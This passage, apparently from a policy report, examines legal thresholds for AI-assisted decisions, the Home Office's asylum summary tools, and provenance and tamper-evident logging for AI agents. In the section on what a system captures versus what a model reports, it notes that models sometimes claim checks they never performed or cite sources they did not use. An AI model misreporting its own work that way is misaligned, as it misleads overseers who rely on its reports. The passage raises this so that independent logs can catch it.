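The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, focuses on the decision. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, with safeguards that include the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

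The word "solely" appears to leave out every analysis that a person reads before deciding. The Court of Justice closed part of that gap in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a debt. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

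The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no sure way to learn how the score was calculated, because the lender did not know and SCHUFA would have had no duty to say.

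Under the judgment, reliance on an analysis counts even when a person formally makes the decision, and the ruling also applies to the organisation that did the analysis. It does not specify how strong the reliance must be. A score that determines the outcome in almost every case meets the test, but a summary that changes the outcome in one case in ten probably does not, even though the person in that case has lost just as much. Oddly, whether a supplier's output is a "decision" also depends on how much its customers rely on it.

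The Commission's wider Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would reword Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are lawful. It would also let an organisation rely on the exception for contracts even where a person could have made the decision. Because the proposal keeps the word "solely", the question in SCHUFA would still arise.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful. It would be difficult to call an official's involvement meaningful if they approved 60 scores in ten minutes. The test is sensible for a manager to apply because it focuses on what the official did. Applying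 it requires evidence of this, which a signature does not provide.

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Its federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact", with or without human oversight, when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or access to government services. "A principal basis" is a lower bar than "solely", and the "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one. But an agency that wants to avoid the label can describe the AI output as one input among many, and outsiders have little way to test that description against the memorandum's wording.

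California's privacy regulator set a higher threshold for regulating automated decision-making technology. Its rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about areas such as credit, housing, employment or healthcare. They do not apply if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that was a key factor in a human decision, and dropping that category took most decision support out of the rules.

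California's three conditions are nevertheless the clearest short account in these laws of what a human decision-maker has to do. An office could use them as a checklist even if the rules do not apply to it.

Colorado's 2024 AI act set one of the lowest thresholds. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, and an AI output could qualify if it helped make the decision and was capable of changing the outcome. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and the state has since moved to replace it with a narrower law on automated decision-making technology. An organisation there should check which law applies before relying on the 2024 definition.

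Under US law, clinical decision support software is not a medical device, and so is not regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets several conditions. One is that the software must enable a health professional to independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify.

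This condition combines the two kinds of test because it requires the maker to intend that users will not rely too heavily on the product. It is also the only one of these rules that makes lighter regulation depend on whether a reader can check the analysis. That gives makers a reason to show their evidence, though a doctor with eight minutes per patient may not look at it.

### The clinics under each rule

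The county's agent ranked 40 clinics so that a board could choose three to close. Thousands of patients may have to travel further for care or go without it. The table shows whether each rule would cover the ranking, regardless of where the county is, if the rule's other conditions were met.

| Rule | What it asks | Does it cover the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Is the system for a use listed in Annex III? | Probably not |
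| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Is an automated output in effect the decision about a person? | No, because it scores clinics |
| UK act of 2025 | Did a person have meaningful involvement in a significant decision about someone? | No, for the same reason |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Is the output a principal basis for a decision with significant effects? | Yes, if a federal agency runs the clinics |
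| California's rules | Does the technology replace human decisions about a consumer? | No |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Is the output a substantial factor in providing or denying a service to a consumer? | Probably not |
| FDA condition | Can a clinician review the basis of a recommendation about a patient? | No, because no patient is under consideration |

Of the rules that don't apply, the AI Act comes closest to applying. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential services, including healthcare, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" such services. A patients' group could argue that closing a clinic reduces a healthcare service, but the European Commission's draft explains those words in terms of decisions about a person's benefits or services, and its examples of high-risk systems all involve individual people or their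 applications. An authority would have to stretch the draft to include a ranking of buildings.

A small change in the request would change whether the agent is high-risk. Suppose the board closes clinic 17 and then asks the agent which of its former patients should get the few hundred hours of home care available. The draft lists prioritising home care as a high-risk use, so the agent would be high-risk for this task, though it probably was not when it helped the board with the closure.

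Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply however heavily the board relied on the table. Even if every member copied the bottom three names straight from it, the closure would not be a decision about an identifiable patient. The rest of the GDPR would still apply to the visit records, which are personal data. If the agent predicted each patient's future need for care and added up the predictions, it would be profiling those patients, but the closure would still be a decision about a service.

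M-25-21 does better because it covers effects on access to critical government services, even when there is no decision about one named person. If the Department of Veterans Affairs ranked its own clinics in this way and relied mainly on the table, the ranking would be high-impact. The memorandum's duties for high-impact uses would not apply to a county that made the same choice with the same agent.

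The gap exists because these laws mostly grew out of individual rights, while collective choices such as where to put a clinic have traditionally been a matter for politics and administrative law. For instance, the public sector equality duty requires an English authority closing a clinic to consider the effect on disabled and older patients, whether or not it uses AI. That division is reasonable as long as board members and the public can understand the analysis well enough to argue about it. It does not justify a manager in assuming that the ranking needs little checking because it is "not high-risk".

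### Too narrow, or too easy to claim?

Businesses and campaigners have criticised the AI Act's exemptions for opposite reasons. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions may be narrower than many providers expect. It notes that systems used in recruitment, credit and migration usually profile people in some way, which rules out an exemption. A company whose tool only sorts job applications can therefore face the full set of high-risk duties.

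The opposite complaint predates the draft. In September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the act, more than 100 civil society organisations called on them to remove the exemptions, arguing that developers would decide for themselves whether the rules applied to them. Legislators kept the exemptions and left each provider to assess its own system. Nobody has to approve the result before the system goes on sale.

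The provider's classification is subject to some checks. The provider must write down the system's intended purpose, why the system is on the Annex III list, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to the authorities on request. The authorities can reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Osborne Clarke adds that there is a commercial check too, because customers will not buy a system if they disagree with the provider's classification. That is plausible for a bank with a legal department, but less so for a small council that, like the provider, would prefer to avoid the duties.

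Both complaints can be right, because one concerns the wording of the conditions and the other concerns who applies them. When providers assess themselves against strict wording, the burden falls on the conscientious ones, while a careless provider loses nothing until an authority checks. William Fry approves of the narrow reading and of the rule on linked systems. Both make it harder to escape the duties by dividing a product into parts that look harmless, but neither helps an authority notice a false claim. The duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how often providers will make false claims.

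Self-assessment may work well enough for tools that search and sort, because an inspector can run the product and see whether it ranks or hides anything. But whether a summary of medical reports is exempt depends partly on whether officials go on to read the reports, and neither the provider nor an inspector testing the software can see that. For summaries, the second complaint seems to me the stronger one.

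The European Commission encourages buyers to look up a claimed exemption in the EU database. A buyer of a summary tool should also ask the provider for the assessment behind the claim and check whether the assessment assumes that staff will read the originals. If it does, the buyer has to give staff time to read them.

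## AI summaries in British asylum decisions

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, also relies on staff to read the original material. It uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search and summarise its reports on other countries. It says the tools assist officials but don't replace any part of a decision, because officials must still read all the evidence. Campaigners doubt that busy officials do this, and no one can tell from the published records whether they do.

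An official interviews the applicant, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A decision-maker, who may not be the interviewer, then judges whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, by comparing their account with conditions in the country they fled. An applicant might, for example, mention in one sentence late in the interview that the police came back for her brother after she left. If the summary omits this and the decision-maker never reads that page, the Home Office may refuse someone it should protect.

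### The two tools

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) writes a short summary of an interview transcript. The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) works like a chatbot. If an official asks whether gay men face violence in a particular country, for example, the tool finds and summarises the relevant passages in the Home Office's country reports. Both tools write new text, so neither passes the first test for retrieval.

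Much of what the public knows about the two tools comes from Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that campaigns against their use. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the group published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, reports that both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The group's earlier policy paper, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), names Methods Analytics as the company that helped develop them.

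APS reached all decision-makers in July 2025, and ACS followed in April 2026. Alex Norris, the minister then responsible, gave conflicting accounts of the ACS date in two written answers to Parliament published on 28 April. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026) reported that ACS had become operational the day before. In the other answer, he wrote that it was not yet operational.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of each tool in two decision-making units. Some staff used the tool while a comparison group worked without it, and both groups logged information about their cases.

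| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The ACS time saving was 32%, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. Staff who had a summary still spent a good deal of time on the transcript, so they can't all have stopped reading it. But 49 minutes is an average, and some staff may have read every page while others read hardly any.

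Specialist staff read every ACS summary before anyone used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. This was a sensible precaution, but because decision-makers in the pilot used only summaries that had passed this check, the pilot provides no evidence about what happens when an official receives a faulty one.

That also limits the finding that ACS had no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers looked at a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld similar proportions, but the evaluation does not give the sample size, and the quality scores may be unreliable. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders inspector's report on decision quality, put the share of satisfactory decisions in the year to October 2025 at 54%. The Home Office's figure for the same period was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. If a scoring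 system can produce a gap of eight percentage points for the same year's work, a small pilot that used it could easily miss a real change in quality.

The survey results are weaker than the percentages suggest because the samples were small. In the evaluation, 23% of ACS users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people's answers counted, so this is about six people. The 5% who were not confident in the accuracy of APS were about two people. Both figures have since appeared in campaign material as if they described caseworkers in general.

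ACS summaries did not show where in the transcript their information came from, because the designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. An official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some interviewees said they saved little time as a result. APS did better, since users reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries.

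None of the ACS users interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but the experiments on product reviews give reason to doubt such self-reports.

The Home Office acknowledged most of the pilots' limits. It had chosen the units because they were available, the data depended on self-reporting, and there were too few ACS cases to test for different effects on every group of applicants. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring their accuracy closely at first, and evaluating them fully afterwards.

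### Checks after the rollout

Once ACS was in general use, specialists checked only a sample of its summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), citing a freedom of information response, reports that of the 203 summaries they checked, 139 passed and 45 failed. The remaining 19 are unexplained. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Electronic Immigration Network's news report on the group's full 20-page findings, gives the same sample size and failure rate and dates the checks to between April and July 2026.

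The failure rate is 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 28% if the sample was random. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30. Counting only those 30 as unfit gives a rate of 15%, with an interval of about 11% to 20%.

Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the Home Office seems to have changed what counts as a failure. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. After the rollout, a summary failed only if specialists judged it not useful for getting to know the case or scored it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also scored its relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts, but a summary could not fail for low relevance alone. A bad omission might still lead a specialist to judge a summary not useful, but the marking scheme is weakest on omissions, which were the main problem in the tests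 on London care records.

Open Rights Group reports that the specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries. That figure is less certain than the failure rate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced. The calculation uses the average number of cases the department handles, 17,515 a month, which gives about 70,000 over four months. But only 62,171 cases were awaiting a first decision in September 2025, so ACS seems unlikely to have summarised 70,000 interviews in its first four months. Even if it produced only 10,000 summaries, the specialists checked 2% of them, whereas every summary in the pilot had a specialist check.

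Decision-makers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15% of 10,000 summaries were unfit for use, staff would have received 1,500 unfit summaries. They may have spotted the errors while reading the transcript and carried on without reporting them, as the Home Office would hope, or they may have missed the errors because they hadn't read the transcript closely enough.

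APS has no equivalent programme of checks. In April, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it, but by August the next minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed the testing was over. The best evidence from users is a survey of decision-makers by Tuckett's inspectorate in July 2025. Of the 138 who rated the AI tools they had used, 72 agreed that the tools gave accurate and relevant information and 21 disagreed. Most respondents who had used an AI tool had used APS, but the question also covered other tools.

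There is also no good evidence that the tools have made the system faster. According to the campaigners' analysis, reported by Electronic Immigration Network, the average number of initial decisions a month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures don't support the idea that saving 23 minutes on a transcript leads to quicker decisions for applicants. They don't show that AI slowed anyone down either, since staffing and the mix of cases may also have changed.

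The evaluation also did not establish whether the tools work equally well for different groups. Norris told Parliament in April that the Home Office had assessed the effects on equality before the pilots and intended to publish an updated assessment once both tools were in use. According to Illingworth, the equality assessments were still unpublished in late October. The Home Office could run the same kind of test as Rickman, changing the applicant's sex or nationality in old transcripts.

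The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". Tuckett's inspectors gathered their evidence before the ACS rollout, and their report covers AI in a single paragraph. No court ruling on the tools, inspection dedicated to them or new official evaluation appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Whether the summaries are lawful

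In March 2026, Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), an opinion it had commissioned from three barristers. It concludes that parts of the Home Office's practice are likely to be unlawful.

The barristers mainly object that the tools create new text, and so can leave out facts that matter to the claim. They compare this with an index, which might direct the decision-maker to three particular paragraphs of the transcript that describe torture. A decision-maker given a summary could rely on it without reading the transcript.

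English law requires a decision-maker to consider all the material evidence in an asylum claim. The barristers think a person must do this, so it is not enough for the AI to have processed the whole transcript. If an official relies on a summary that omits the police visit to the applicant's brother, the official has failed to consider that visit. Factual errors in a summary are a separate problem, because a court can overturn a decision based on a serious factual mistake.

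The Home Office says that people make the decisions. Norris told Parliament that nobody can use ACS to decide a claim, that decision-makers must read all the evidence, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. The barristers accept that no issue would arise over the duty to consider evidence if the decision-maker used the summaries as an aid but properly considered all the source material. The disagreement about this duty is therefore more about whether officials do this in practice than about the law.

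The saving of 23 minutes out of 72 could come from quicker reading, skipped pages or both. The barristers suspect that officials rely on the summaries, because it is hard to see how the tools could save time if everyone still read everything carefully. That suspicion is reasonable, but users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher on the basis of the claim, and someone who already knows the outline of a long transcript can read it faster.

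Working conditions make staff more likely to skip some of the reading. In the survey for Tuckett, 84% of decision-makers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 2% said quality. Under that pressure, a rule that staff must read everything is weak evidence that they do. But the same report shows that officials working mostly without ACS also missed things. Inspectors who examined 102 cases found that officials had explored important facts inadequately and assessed them poorly in decisions. A good summary might help a tired official notice a point they would otherwise overlook.

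The barristers' concession may also be too generous. A decision-maker who reads the summary and then the whole transcript could still give too much weight to the points the summary emphasised. Summaries of product reviews, after all, had more influence on people who read them first. The Home Office could reduce this risk by asking staff to read the transcript first, but the summary would then be much less useful for introducing the case.

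The barristers also argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about the AI and show them its summaries. Applicants or their lawyers can get the transcript and the audio recording but not the summary, although they are the people most likely to notice errors in it. The barristers add that data protection law gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data. The Home Office does not tell applicants about ACS, reasoning that it is only an additional aid and that the decision-maker still has to review the full transcript.

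This argument for disclosure holds even if officials read the transcript, because a careful reader may still keep a mistaken first impression from the summary. An applicant who saw the summary could correct the mistake before the decision instead of on appeal. Some applicants would need the summary translated, and lawyers might dispute its wording, but these drawbacks seem acceptable when a mistake could send someone back to be tortured, especially as the department has found that a substantial share of the summaries it checked were unfit.

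### A record that could settle the dispute

The barristers want an audit trail of each step in a decision, and the Home Office has at least part of one. Norris told Parliament that the department logs the questions staff ask "the tool", apparently meaning APS, and that auditors can examine them. But auditors also need the tool's answers, because a sensible question can produce a misleading answer.

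For ACS, the record would have to include the exact summary the decision-maker saw, the time they opened it, and the versions of the model and prompt. Regenerating the summary during an appeal would not be an adequate substitute, because a language model can produce different text from the same transcript and the Home Office may have changed the prompt since the decision.

The record should also show whether the decision-maker opened the transcript, when, and which pages they viewed. If nobody opened it before a refusal, the Home Office could not claim that the decision-maker had read all the evidence, unless they had used a copy outside the system. If the decision-maker had it open for 50 minutes, the log would support the Home Office's account without proving it, since they could have been doing something else. Page logs would also let managers monitor how fast people read. Because 70%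 of the staff surveyed wanted to leave within a year, the department would be wise to let only auditors see them.

A log inside ACS would miss some uses of AI. Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, though managers said they had dealt with these cases.

The summary's effect on the decision is the hardest thing to establish. An auditor could compare the transcript, the summary and the decision letter. If the letter repeats a mistake that appears in the summary but not in the transcript, the official very probably relied on the summary. If the letter discusses something that the summary left out, the official must have got it from another source, most likely the transcript. An omission from both the summary and the letter is more ambiguous, because the official may have read the passage and thought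 it unimportant. A short note of the official's reasons would help here, as would any corrections from the applicant.

The Home Office could start with the 45 summaries that its specialists have already failed. Someone outside the team could check whether each summary's fault reappears in the decision letter, leaving out cases that are still undecided or in which a specialist warned the decision-maker. If the faults reappeared in ten letters, the department could no longer maintain that the summaries have no influence on decisions. If they reappeared in none, it would have much better evidence for that claim than its interviews with staff, though a sample of 45 could not rule out a problem in a few per cent of cases.

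## What to record and how to capture it

The records that could settle the dispute over the asylum summaries exist only if software or a person made them at the time. An organisation therefore has to choose what to record before an analysis starts, without knowing which decisions people will challenge.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a security design for limiting what powerful agents can do, summarises compliance guidance on log entries. Under that guidance, each entry should record the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data it accessed and their sensitivity, the operation, the outcome of any policy check, and a timestamp. Software should create the entry when the event happens rather than reconstruct it afterwards. With those fields, the county could establish whether the agent had permission to open the visit records, but not why clinic 17 came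 second from bottom.

### The contents of a record

To redo or challenge an analysis, a reviewer needs more.

| Item | Question it answers | In the clinic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Data version and access filter | Which rows could the agent see? | The visit records as they stood that day, and any rows hidden from the analyst's account |
| Retrieved passages | What text did the model have to work from? | The complaints that the search returned, in order |
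| Prompts and templates | What did anyone ask for? | The analyst's request and the vendor's standing instructions |
| Model version and settings | What produced the text? | The exact model name, temperature and seed |
| Code and its outputs | How did the agent calculate the figures? | The query behind the ranked table, and its result |
| Discarded runs | What else did anyone try? | The three queries before the final one |
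| What the user saw | What could have influenced the decision? | The summary and table as the board received them |
| Edits and approvals | What did a person change or accept? | The analyst's changes to the draft, and who released it |

The access filter is easy to leave out of the record. Many databases hide rows from users who lack permission to see them, so two people can run the same query on the same table and get different totals. A reviewer with wider access than the analyst might rerun the query, get a different ranking and wrongly conclude that the agent had miscounted.

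The analyst's request is usually only part of the prompt, because vendors wrap it in a template of instructions that the user may never see. These instructions can affect the output. Peters and Chin-Yee found that even a request for accuracy can make a model overgeneralise more.

The record should include discarded runs, even though the final result does not depend on them. If the analyst had kept changing the query until clinic 17 fell into the bottom three, the final query would look exactly the same as one the agent reached by fixing two typing errors, and only the discarded runs would reveal the difference.

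Edits matter for a similar reason, because without a record of them the board cannot tell whether the agent or the analyst first called a clinic "least needed". On approvals, an article published by IAPP warns that many organisations offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It calls for naming the reviewer, stating their authority to decide, defining what triggers an intervention, and recording what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

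A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions some agents periodically replace their earlier messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which identifiers and fixed constraints each compaction kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript. Without this record, a reviewer may find an instruction from the analyst near the top of the transcript and assume that the agent still had it two hours later.

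Some agents also carry notes from one session to the next. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent's search favours it. If the county's agent had kept a definition of "need" from an earlier project, the new session's log might not show anyone choosing it. The record should therefore include any stored notes the agent read, with their dates and origins.

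Most of these records need little storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a figure of 512 bytes per logged event, so a run with a thousand events takes up about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day take up about half a terabyte. Entries are small because they mostly hold identifiers and pointers to content stored elsewhere. The content takes more room, but even at a kilobyte per row, a copy of the county's 120,000 visit records would need only 120 megabytes. A company whose agent answers thousands of questions a day from large tables can't copy the data each time. It can instead use a database that keeps old versions and record which version the agent read, as long as routine clean-up doesn't delete that version.

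### The W3C's PROV model

A folder containing all these items would still leave the reader to work out how they fit together. PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard, gives different systems a common way to describe those connections. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define its three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a version of a table.
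- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

Here is a short record of the step in which the county's agent ranked the clinics, in PROV's own notation:

```
entity(visits, [ ex:version="2026-09-14" ])
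entity(query4, [ prov:type='prov:Plan' ])
entity(ranking)
activity(rank, 2026-09-14T14:05:00, 2026-09-14T14:05:08)
agent(ai, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(analyst, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])

used(rank, visits)
wasGeneratedBy(ranking, rank)
wasDerivedFrom(ranking, visits)
wasAssociatedWith(rank, ai, query4)
actedOnBehalfOf(ai, analyst, rank)
```

The first six lines name the things involved, and the other five connect them. An activity called "rank" used the visit records and generated the ranking, which derives from those records. The AI carried out the activity on the analyst's behalf, following query 4. Under PROV's definition of delegation, the analyst keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

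The first line includes a version because the aspects used to describe an entity have to stay fixed. If clinics add visits every day, Monday's table and Tuesday's table are different entities, and a record that lists only "the visits table" does not identify which one the agent read.

The line about derivation adds information because an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Likewise, the agent might have opened a file of patient complaints during the ranking step without the complaints affecting any clinic's position. PROV does not specify how to establish a derivation, so a reader should ask who or what asserted it.

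In PROV, a named set of descriptions is called a bundle and is itself an entity, so a record can also include who wrote it and when. The county could keep one bundle from the vendor's software and another from the analyst, so that if the two conflicted, a reader would know which account came from which source.

Times, versions and most other details are optional in PROV, so a valid record can be nearly empty. An office that adopts the standard still needs its own list of required fields.

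### Data pipelines and agent traces

Few people would write such records by hand. Companies that move data through many automated steps often have software do it, and OpenLineage is an open standard for that purpose. OpenLineage's *Object Model* resembles PROV but is built around jobs, runs and datasets. A query the county runs every night would be one job with a new run each night. The system sends a message when a run starts and another when it finishes, and software joins the messages from many jobs into a lineage graph.

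OpenLineage adds to PROV's basic types by defining sets of extra fields, called facets. These hold details such as the text of a database query, the version of the code, the version of the dataset, and the number of rows and blanks in the input. Another facet records the lineage of individual columns, so a reader could find out which columns of the visit records fed into a clinic's score. Row counts are particularly useful because they can expose a join that has duplicated visits. But the dataset's version is available only if the database assigns one, so if the analyst uploads a spreadsheet, somebody has to save a copy.

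OpenLineage's main facets concern data and code, but an AI agent also exchanges text with a model. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does, has added conventions for recording these exchanges. It divides a run into spans, each covering one operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include fields for the temperature, the seed (a number that makes a repeat of the same output more likely) and the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Separate fields record the model that the software requested and the one that produced the response. A request for "gpt-4" might go to a particular dated version, and an office that has tested one version for bias needs to know if a different one was used. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend the scheme from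 single model calls to whole agents.

The prompts and the model's answers are opt-in fields because they are likely to contain personal data. An office that turns on tracing with the default settings might therefore see that its agent called a model 30 times in an afternoon, but not the prompts or the answers. An engineer can use such a log to find a slow step, but a reviewer can't use it to check a summary.

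Opting in puts patients' details in a system that engineers use for debugging, which may have looser access rules than the health records they came from. OpenTelemetry allows users to filter or shorten messages, but this may remove a passage that somebody later disputes. It is safer to keep the full text in the restricted system and log only a pointer to it and its digital fingerprint, much as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests.

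Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reported in May that the conventions were still in development and that every release since version 1.37 had changed them. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. Anyone storing traces for several years should record which version of the conventions each trace follows.

### What the system captures and what the model reports

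Suppose the county's agent ends its report with "I checked these totals against last year's figures." Models sometimes describe checks they never made, but the harness (the software that passes messages to the model and runs the tools it requests) keeps a separate log. If that log is complete and contains no request for last year's figures, and nobody supplied them in a prompt, the agent's claim is false.

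*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links in a record by origin. The harness records some links as it runs. A person or another model infers others afterwards, for example by judging that a passage supports a claim. The agent declares the rest itself, as when it cites a source. The survey rates these declared links as the weakest evidence. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note that it never mentions.

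The same caution applies to a model's written reasoning, which is more text from the model, not an observation of the computation that produced the answer. The reasoning is worth keeping because it can suggest where to look, but the record should label it as the agent's own account.

Logs written by the harness are better evidence than the model's own account because the harness records events whether or not the model would have mentioned them, and the model's errors cannot affect the record. But the harness does not log what staff do in other tools, such as the chatbots that some asylum officials used.

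A more detailed log will not always show whether something influenced a result. A reviewer usually has to run the analysis again without it and see what changes. The trace survey by Wang and colleagues therefore advises developers of auditable agents to log each step but nothing finer, and to spend the money they save on the ability to replay a session and on a procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim. Similarly, a log can show that a board member opened the summary, but not whether it materially influenced the member's decision.

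Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the provider can rerun the session, and a newer model's answer reveals little about why the old one wrote what it did. For a consequential decision, it makes sense to run replay tests before the vote. An office could also choose a model with downloadable weights and keep its own copy, if it is willing to maintain the software and hardware to run it.

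The loss is smaller when the model wrote code. Query 4 is ordinary database code, so anyone with the saved visit records can run it again and get the same ranking without any AI. If the model had read several hundred complaints and ranked the clinics on its overall impression, nobody could reproduce the ranking once the model was gone. This is a good reason to ask for code when an agent could do a task either way.

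### Tamper-evident logs

The organisation that runs an agent usually also holds its log, and could edit it. That hardly matters to an engineer fixing a fault, but it matters a great deal to a patients' group that suspects the county of tidying up after the vote. A hash chain makes such editing detectable. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

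Here rᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its hash, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working version whose chain starts from the fixed word "GENESIS". A small program recalculates every hash and reports the first mismatch.

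Suppose somebody alters record 212 in a log of 1,000. The record no longer matches h₂₁₂. If they replace h₂₁₂ as well, record 213 fails the check, because its hash was calculated from the old h₂₁₂. To hide the change, they have to recalculate all 789 hashes from h₂₁₂ to h₁₀₀₀.

Unfortunately, a computer can do that in a fraction of a second. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, acknowledges that someone with enough access can rewrite the whole table, and that only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere will reveal the change. It suggests keeping that copy in storage that nobody can overwrite, or in a public log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. The county could simply email h₁₀₀₀ to an outside auditor when it sends the board its papers. The email would also reveal if someone had deleted the last 50 records, which checking the chain alone would miss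 because the remaining 950 would still form a valid chain.

Hash chaining adds negligible delay, with a median of about 48 microseconds per event in one system cited by *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The greater danger is that people will read too much into a successful check. An intact chain, with an outside copy of its last hash, proves that nobody has changed the log since the outsider received that hash. It does not prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them, or that the software logged everything. If the harness never recorded discarded runs, the chain will still be intact. The check also doesn't assess the quality of the analysis, so the log will pass even if the analysis used a badly chosen measure of need.

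Data protection law may also require the county to erase a patient's details, but removing a row breaks the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers only a fingerprint of each entry's content, and the content is stored alongside it in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the software wipes the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. An auditor can still prove that a decision took place and what its outcome was. However, a program can identify a short value such as a patient number from its fingerprint by trying every possible number, unless the fingerprint also includes a secret value.

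This solves the conflict for questions about who did what. But checking whether a summary left out a complaint requires both the complaint and the summary, so the county should keep the content for at least as long as people can challenge the decision. The county also has to look beyond the log, since a deleted patient record may survive in an agent's stored notes.

### Logging duties under the AI Act

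The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). These events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

Providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that, for Annex III systems, the postponement to December 2027 covers the chapter containing these articles.

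These duties fall well short of full lineage. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the article sets out what the logs are for but does not mention prompts, data versions, code, discarded runs or what the user saw, or require anyone to link events to a particular conclusion. A provider could probably comply without keeping enough information for a reviewer to reconstruct even one summary.

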